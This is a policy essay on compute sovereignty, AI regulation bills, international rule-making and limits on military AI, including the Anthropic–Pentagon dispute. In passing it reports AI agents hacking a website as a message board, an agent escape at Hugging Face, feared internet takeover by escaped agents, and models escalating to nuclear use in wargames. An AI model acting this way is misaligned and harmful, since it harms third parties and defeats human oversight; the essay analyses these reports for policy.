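A country in the Compute Desert could pass the world's strictest cap on training without affecting any model. People who want strong limits on AI therefore have a reason to want some of the world's compute in countries that would enforce them. But the safety benefit comes from enforcing limits on that compute, so anyone who defends domestic capacity for this reason has to accept some limits.

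A new training cluster gives the government something to control, but it also adds to the amount of AI that somebody needs to control. So building one in order to regulate it makes the world safer only if the work would otherwise have gone to a place with weaker rules. Developers may also prefer to avoid a country with strict rules.

A large market can give a state some of the control over AI that hosting compute would. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that sell models in the EU, wherever they trained them. American states also regulate developers based elsewhere. Tam notes in *United States* that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, although the leading ones are mostly in California. These laws depend on companies wanting customers in the EU or Illinois. They would not stop a developer that kept its model in-house, where some of the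 most worrying incidents of 2026 began.

### Territory and nationality

As with the Abu Dhabi cloud, a data centre's host country can send police into the building, while the home country of the company that runs it can demand its records. The host can also cut off the electricity. The home country can fine the company and prosecute its managers, but under international law it cannot send inspectors abroad without the host's consent.

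The host state is therefore usually better placed to stop a training run than to find out what it is for. If an American cloud company ran a data centre in Norway, the Norwegian government could switch it off within minutes, but the customer records might be in Seattle. The US government could demand the records quickly but would have to rely on the company to stop the machines.

Richardson and colleagues suggest that governments could use their own cloud companies to keep records, verify developers' promises about compute and enforce rules abroad. Washington could use this approach on chips that have already left the United States, which is an advantage over export controls. China has passed laws that require its companies to hand over data stored abroad.

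Foreign rules might therefore apply inside a smaller host's own data centres. The host could avoid most of that by using a domestic operator, or by signing an agreement that set out in advance which government could order what. Such an agreement would be much cheaper than another cluster.

### What government testers can examine

AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing bodies, need chips to examine open-weight models, but they do not need permission. They did not need Moonshot's consent to test Kimi K3, for example. A rich country can easily afford the 64 chips that the company recommends, but poorer countries may not be able to. Participants in a discussion described by Duke University warned that governments without affordable compute cannot test or audit AI.

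For testing closed models, access matters much more than compute. A tester in London can send questions to a model in Virginia, but only the developer can switch off the model's safeguards or provide an early version. *At UK’s AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing* reported in 2023 that leading developers had agreed at Britain's first AI summit to work with governments on testing before release. This cooperation is still largely voluntary in the United States. An executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026 asked agencies to arrange up to 30 days of early access, but MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

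Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to block Fable and Mythos anyway. In August, five Democratic senators complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The June order against foreign users also exposed a weakness in Britain's position because, as written, it covered British government testers, who would have needed an American licence to keep examining either model.

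The United States hosts most of the world's compute but spends little on examining AI. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American centre's allocation at about $10 million a year, one-eighth of AISI's budget. The centre has also been easy to change. It exists by decision of the Commerce Secretary rather than by law, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

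Neither body can count on hearing about a company's internal accidents. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked a German website and used it as a message board. The public learned of this in September, when Reuters reported that company officials had known for weeks (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). A legal duty to report the incident might have made it public sooner, but more data centres in America or Germany would not have.

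### What the American bills would add

Members of Congress proposed several such duties in late 2026, but none had become law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table adds a fourth bill, the American AI Security Act, based on MeriTalk's account.

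| Bill | Who would examine models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet federal standards, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
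| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency | Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to regulate models before release. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, and CAISI could limit the "inputs" to frontier development, which presumably include compute. CAISI could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents these rules as a minimum that U.S. states could exceed.

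The delay is a serious weakness. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, well after the date by which Amodei fears escaped agents could take over much of the internet.

The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible extension of another 30, and let the developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline. An agency with too few testers would therefore approve models by default. The bill's sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, wants government reviewers because private ones lack the capacity and the security clearances.

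The original FRONTIER Act of July already covered more than released products. It required large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *Frontier Act section by section* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The government could also suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

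These bills mostly regulate developers, not data centres. Congress has power over OpenAI and Anthropic because they are American companies with American staff, and it would keep most of that power if they trained their next models in Finland. Where the companies are based therefore seems to matter more for control than where the chips are.

Government-owned compute would matter more under two other proposals. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put compulsory testing in the Department of Energy. The department already runs some of the world's largest supercomputers. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed testing high-risk systems in isolated government facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters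 for AI Companies* (2026). Isolation would prevent an escape like the one at Hugging Face if the government configured its tests more carefully than the companies did. These facilities would need enough chips to run many copies of a model, a small fraction of the number needed to train one.

### Britain's attempt to write the rules

Some supporters of domestic capacity say that a country without it will have no say in international rules on AI. Britain is trying to gain influence mainly through expertise. It has only a small share of the world's compute, but it has AISI, and Google DeepMind is based in London.

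Britain will also chair the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" on AI, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). He cited the small working groups the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis as a method that had worked.

On November 30 Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and incidents; independent experts should check how developers manage the risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham offered AISI's help to companies and other countries. AISI is to publish proposed technical standards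 before the G20 meets in Miami, and he wants an agreement at the Manchester summit on November 27–28, 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

Burnham's warnings rest on AISI's work. He quoted a letter in which the institute said AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also reports AISI's judgement that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. A government without its own testers would have had to rely on the companies for such a judgement.

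Other governments may not accept the compact. Trump has dismissed international guardrails, and the G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which came out of a September meeting in North Carolina, opens with productivity and growth. The United States chaired the G20 then, so Britain can at least change the agenda.

Britain can use its expertise and its position as chair to propose rules, but it can't make the largest powers accept them. An agreement without the United States and China would leave out about 82% of the world's AI compute. Those two countries can make almost any treaty on frontier training ineffective by staying out of it. No other country is close to having that power, and Britain won't gain it from the twentyfold expansion of public compute it plans by 2030. For a middle-sized country that wants influence over the rules, spending another $80 million a year on testers is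 probably better than buying another few thousand chips.

### Hosts with money at stake

A government that has invested in an AI industry may become less willing to regulate it. An early example came in November 2023, when the EU was completing the AI Act and France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the general-purpose models underlying many AI products. They preferred codes of conduct. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were promising developers, and both had lobbied against strict rules. The final law included binding obligations anyway, perhaps because the other 24 member states had less of an AI industry to protect.

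Nvidia's influence in Washington is a more recent case. Lau and colleagues report that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell H200 chips to China, after months of lobbying by its CEO, Jensen Huang. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. If each chip equalled an H100, they would amount to almost a third of all the compute available to China, as estimated by ChinaTalk. None had been shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments.

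Commerce also investigated Megaspeed for months over suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted its agents and the case passed to the Justice Department. The department says it followed proper procedure. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, but in November 2026 Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the company's board to reinstate him, and it did. After that intervention, Trump does not look like a detached regulator of Nvidia's exports.

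The conflict would be sharper if the state owned shares in AI companies, because it would then lose money whenever it delayed a dangerous model. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* mentions reports that senior officials had discussed taking stakes in major AI companies, and that Altman had suggested OpenAI might give the government a stake.

Developers that call for regulation also try to shape it. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. Safety advocates made similar criticisms.

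However, California is home to most of the leading American developers and still passed SB 53. Despite its closeness to the industry, the Trump administration took an American company's best models off the market in June. After the Huang scandal, members of both parties pushed for tighter chip controls. In these cases, industry influence made regulation weaker and less predictable but didn't prevent it.

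The choice of regulator could reduce the problem. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress decided that one agency should not do both and divided the commission's work in 1974. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would all put the new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which also helps American companies sell their products abroad. The administration has also considered a body modelled on the one through which American brokers regulate themselves, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That might bring the regulator even closer to the companies.

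## Limits on military AI

Civilian AI laws usually exempt the armed forces. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not cover systems that governments use only for defence or national security. Most of the military limits under discussion would not reduce the computing capacity in a country's data centres. People who oppose limits on AI for security reasons might still seem to have their best case here, since armies and intelligence agencies use AI to make their countries more secure.

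### The Pentagon's strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the American military's AI strategy on January 9, 2026, in a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon is now called. He ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and began seven projects. One is meant to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Another develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. A third gives the department's three million soldiers and civilians access to leading commercial models.

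Hegseth wants new models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification among the processes that can delay AI, and he created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not imposed by statute. He also gave officials 180 days to start including permission for "any lawful use" in contracts for AI services.

The plan relies on domestic capacity. Hegseth counts computing power among America's main advantages over its adversaries, promises to spend heavily on more of it, and expects to benefit from the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are investing.

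Hegseth assumes that rivals will not limit themselves, describing military AI as an "arms race" that will last for the foreseeable future. He addresses the trade-off between security and safety in one sentence: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how reliably an AI system does what its users intend. The memorandum does not name a rival or estimate how close any rival is or how much damage an accident might do, though a classified annex may. Hegseth's judgement could be right for software that schedules repairs and wrong for a weapon that chooses its own targets, but he applies it to both.

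In *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, Singh (2026) objects that Hegseth has turned an unproven claim about a race into an order that nobody in the department can question. That is a fair criticism of his reasoning, but it doesn't show that there is no race. If Anthropic is right about the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek models for swarms, American planners have to account for it.

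Hegseth has since gone further and proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials were working to short deadlines by early December.

### What each kind of limit would cost

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action after someone switches it on. Governments could ban some of these weapons, or allow them but require human control over attacks. A company that supplies AI to an army can also set conditions on its use. These limits have very different drawbacks, but politicians often treat them as a single question of whether to hold the military back.

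| Limit | Computing capacity lost | What the armed forces would give up |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on some autonomous weapons | Almost none | Those weapons, which matters most where nothing else can do the job |
| Required human control | None | Staff time, and some speed |
| A supplier's conditions on use | None, unless the supplier withdraws | The forbidden uses, or that supplier's models |

A ban on autonomous drones takes away little of a country's computing capacity, because the software that steers a drone runs on a small computer inside it. As with Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, the military loss depends on whether something else can do the same job. A drone flown remotely by a person can usually replace an autonomous one, except where the enemy jams the radio link.

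The main drawback of human control is delay. American forces used Anthropic's Claude to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 officers. At an hour per target, the same shift would need 125 officers. The American military could staff either. Delay matters much more in missile defence, where a crew may have only seconds to act. A sensible rule would let a commander switch on an automatic defence for a limited time and area without approving every shot.

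The premise that restraint reduces domestic capacity is therefore false, or nearly so, for all three limits. An opponent has to argue instead that the limit would hurt deployment by leaving the country's forces slower or worse armed than a rival's.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

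A group of government experts spent three years drafting possible rules. During their session in March 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate from the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. But on the last day of the final session, American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards in about 15 hours of closed talks. They cut a requirement that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", a clause on ethics, and a provision that a person check certain targets identified by AI before a strike. The two delegations each brought about ten lawyers, many more than the others, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which also draws on the Post. The experts adopted the weakened report on September 4.

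In November the parties met to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations. By the middle of the week 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the majority gave way during the last night. First it dropped the commitment to a protocol, the convention's form of binding treaty. At about two in the morning it offered to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but the Los Angeles Times' *Nations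 agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) also reports that the talks were extended for two years with no commitment to binding rules.

Russia led the opposition to a binding treaty. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had acted in bad faith, whereas the Americans had looked for a compromise, although they too were unwilling to accept a binding treaty. South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays the Guardian's account. All of them are developing weapons that use AI. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) notes that the reluctant states were generally those that had the technology. Most of the others had little to give up, so their support is weak evidence that a major military power would lose little under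 a ban.

China and Ukraine do not fit this pattern. Both have advanced drone industries, and both have said they support a new protocol or would accept one. China's position may restrict it little, because it has long defined the weapons it would ban very narrowly. Among other things, they must be impossible to switch off and able to teach themselves new behaviour, and few armies would want such a weapon. Ukraine is a clearer exception, because it uses AI-guided drones against a country that refuses to accept limits on them.

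Russia's conduct supports the premise that rivals would not limit themselves, which is a good reason for the United States not to adopt a ban alone. But the draft would have applied to Russia too, so Russia's conduct was a poor reason to remove safeguards from it. The United States also had signs that China, its main rival, might agree to some limits, since American delegates said that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week.

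Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate outside the convention, as governments did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants early action and cites blinding laser weapons, which states banned in 1995 before armies used them widely. But those lasers were never very important to any army, and the landmine ban has proved fragile. Russia, China and the United States never joined it, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left since late 2025 because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major powers could be just as fragile, though it might still discourage the use of those weapons.

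### A summit on principles

A separate series of summits deals with responsible military AI in general. At the latest one, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, and testing. The United States and China did not endorse them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, since they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while rivals moved ahead.

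The principles were not binding and did not take weapons or chips away from anyone, so a loss of domestic computing capacity can't explain the refusals. The United States had endorsed a similar document at the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024. Its change of position seems to reflect the Trump administration's general dislike of international rules on AI more than any new military need.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

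Since 2025, the most effective limits on particular military uses of AI have probably come from suppliers. That July, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's model Claude then ran on classified networks through Maven, a system from the American company Palantir that combines battlefield data and suggests targets. Anthropic's conditions barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance within the United States or in fully autonomous weapons.

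These conditions conflicted with Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop them, and on February 27, 2026 Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label normally associated with hostile foreign suppliers. Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Sam Altman said that agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. According to Singh, Altman later conceded that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and he changed its terms after a public backlash.

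Anthropic sued over two designations that Hegseth made under different laws, and the courts have disagreed. On August 27 a federal judge in California struck down the one made under a law about sabotage by an "adversary". The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

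On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind this designation covers the risk that "any person" might interfere with a system, so the government did not have to show bad intent. The majority thought the dispute was over a contract term and had nothing to do with Anthropic's public statements. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this law as well.

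The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that officials feared loss of life if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this reasonable. The government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery, but the court accepted that the company could influence the model through training and updates.

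The exclusion from military contracts remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, though Morse expected it to grant the rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

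Anthropic's conditions do not seem to have hindered the military much. Claude helped identify the targets in Iran while the company was still insisting on the conditions, which allowed this use because people made the final decisions. Removing Claude looked more disruptive. Singh cites a report that commanders depended on it so heavily that the government was ready to compel access until it had a replacement.

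The exclusion did not ruin Anthropic either. The company says it has lost billions of dollars in business, but it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller contractor would probably have given in.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On September 25, 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a foreign customer, Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. The Guardian and two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, had reported in August that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The archive covered millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank, and much of it was in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and its investigation found evidence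 that supported parts of the report.

Microsoft's withdrawal had a limited effect. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said the withdrawal had not damaged the army's capabilities. Microsoft kept its other Israeli military contracts. It acted only after journalists published the story, because it does not normally look at what its customers store.

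In both disputes a supplier could refuse something that the customer's own government allowed. An army with its own models and data centres would face no such refusal. Domestic capacity alone doesn't remove this limit, because a domestic supplier can also refuse, as Anthropic could with the Pentagon. The army would have to control the model itself, for example by running an open-weight one. A contract can also stop a supplier from refusing. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that Israel's cloud agreement with Google and Amazon forbids them to cut off the government, even if the government breaks their usual terms.

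Competition among suppliers also weakens the limits they set on military use. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic within hours, at least on paper. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* mentions the Pentagon's plans to use Grok, from Elon Musk's company, on classified networks. A supplier's conditions restrain an army for long only if competitors set similar conditions or the supplier's model is much better than theirs.

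### Whether suppliers should decide

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. On this view, the government is elected and is accountable for the armed forces, while Anthropic's managers are unelected. Officials also need to know before a battle what their equipment will do. A commander whose model might refuse an order is in much the same position as the allies who lost access to Fable in June 2026, except that the supplier is a company.

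This reply is strong against conditions that a supplier invents or reinterprets during an operation. It is weaker against conditions in a signed contract, which the government can plan around or avoid by buying elsewhere. Declining to sell a product for one purpose does not put a company in command of the army. However, the public has no say in what a supplier allows, and a less scrupulous company could use the same freedom to sell to anyone.

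The phrase "any lawful use" also protects the public only as far as the law does. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and the main American rule is a Pentagon directive, last updated in 2023, that requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force. In June 2026 Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise it, but no new version had appeared by late September, according to the news outlet RTVI. The executive branch can change such a directive without Congress, so people who want elected representatives to decide have good reason to want Congress to write the limits into law. That would also spare companies from setting their own.

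### Results on the battlefield

The war in Ukraine offers the best evidence that military AI can improve a country's security. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, often in the last few hundred metres before impact. With AI guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and the drone's camera and computer steer it the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need an average of about 1.3 drones for each hit instead of 6.7.

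These figures are not from a controlled trial, and developers benefit from high ones. But the mechanism is simple and the advantage is probably real. Requiring human control would not remove it, because a person has chosen the target. Operators increasingly give tasks to groups of drones instead of flying each one, but manufacturers expect people to keep deciding whether to strike, as RBC-Ukraine reports.

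Russia has this advantage too. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence found a small Nvidia computer in a Russian attack drone that could search for targets by itself. America's huge lead in data-centre chips did not keep that computer from Russia. Both sides also get round jamming without AI, by controlling drones through a long, thin fibre-optic cable.

The effect of choosing targets faster is harder to judge. Nobody has published evidence that hitting a thousand targets in one day, instead of over a longer period, made Americans safer. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites reports linking military AI to serious civilian harm in Iran and Gaza. Such reports rarely show what would have happened without the AI. AI could reduce civilian deaths by making targeting more accurate, or increase them by speeding up targeting and so allowing more strikes.

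The most detailed allegations concern Lavender, an Israeli system that rated how likely Palestinians in Gaza were to belong to armed groups. Yuval Abraham wrote in +972 Magazine in April 2024, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that it had marked as many as 37,000 people. He reported that the army had found it wrong in about 10% of cases and that officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on each name. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said the system was a database for comparing intelligence sources. If the officers were right, a person approved every target, but sometimes so quickly that the check was unlikely to catch a mistake. A rule on human control therefore needs to specify how much time and information the reviewer must have.

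Automated weapons have also killed people on their own side. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries, which worked largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen. Those batteries were far simpler than today's AI, but their crews had the same difficulty deciding when to distrust the machine.

The Pentagon's current safeguards look weak. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the more than 300 military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their projects' requirements did not match the department's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone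 would monitor the systems after deployment. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts.

Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and a team that finds risks may just be doing its job. The staffing figure is more worrying, because the Pentagon told the investigators it was unlikely to fill the vacancies. Seven more salaries would cost little compared with the strategy's spending on compute.

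### Escalation at machine speed

Faster decisions can help an army win a battle but also make war more likely. If two countries' systems react to each other in seconds, a false alarm or a stray drone could set off an exchange before any leader understood what had happened. Each side might also fear that waiting for a human decision would let the other strike first, which would worsen the security dilemma.

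No war has yet started this way, so the evidence comes from simulations. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND describe a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the human players did not intend. For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models act as the leaders of imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, and a model in a game faces no real consequences. The studies show that the danger is plausible, but not how likely it is.

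In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not require either country to give up chips or warheads, and each has its own reasons to comply, since no government wants a program to start a nuclear war on its behalf. But neither country can check what the other's command system does, so compliance depends only on self-interest.

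### Ukraine's dependence on foreign networks

Ukraine's experience suggests that a state at war needs technology that others can't switch off. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) credits Ukraine's innovative use of cheap drones partly to Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Ukrainian forces use tens of thousands of Starlink terminals to send drone video and coordinate artillery. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. According to a 2025 Reuters report, which SpaceX disputed, he also ordered Starlink shut down over part of the front during Ukraine's counteroffensive in late September 2022.

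The American government has used similar power. In March 2025 it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to press the country towards peace talks. It also suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images bought under an American contract. Ukrainian drones and their software still worked, but commanders had less information about where to send them and less warning of Russian attacks.

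Ukraine has also benefited from a supplier's control. Russian troops had obtained Starlink terminals through middlemen, and in February 2026 SpaceX blocked every terminal in the area except those Ukraine had registered, so many Russian units lost their connection. Russia had relied on an enemy's supplier, which was more reckless than Ukraine's reliance on a friend's, but both cases show how much power the supplier has.

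Ukraine controls some of what it needs. Its military has collected millions of hours of drone video, which developers use to train models that recognise vehicles and soldiers. These models are small enough to train on modest hardware. Satellites are far more expensive, and Ukraine can't replace Starlink by itself. Its best protection is probably a second foreign supplier and a European network that it helps to run.

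More data centres in Ukraine would have had drawbacks as well as benefits. A week before the invasion in February 2022, Ukraine changed its law to allow government data to be stored in foreign clouds, and officials then moved important records abroad. Early in the war, Russia hit a government data centre with a cruise missile. Ukraine kept those records because foreign companies held copies, but its armed forces were also learning how much a foreign company could withhold. For a country under bombardment, sovereignty over AI means having drones that work without a link, stored models, its own data and several ways to communicate. A cap on frontier training or a rule that people must approve targets would leave all of these in place.
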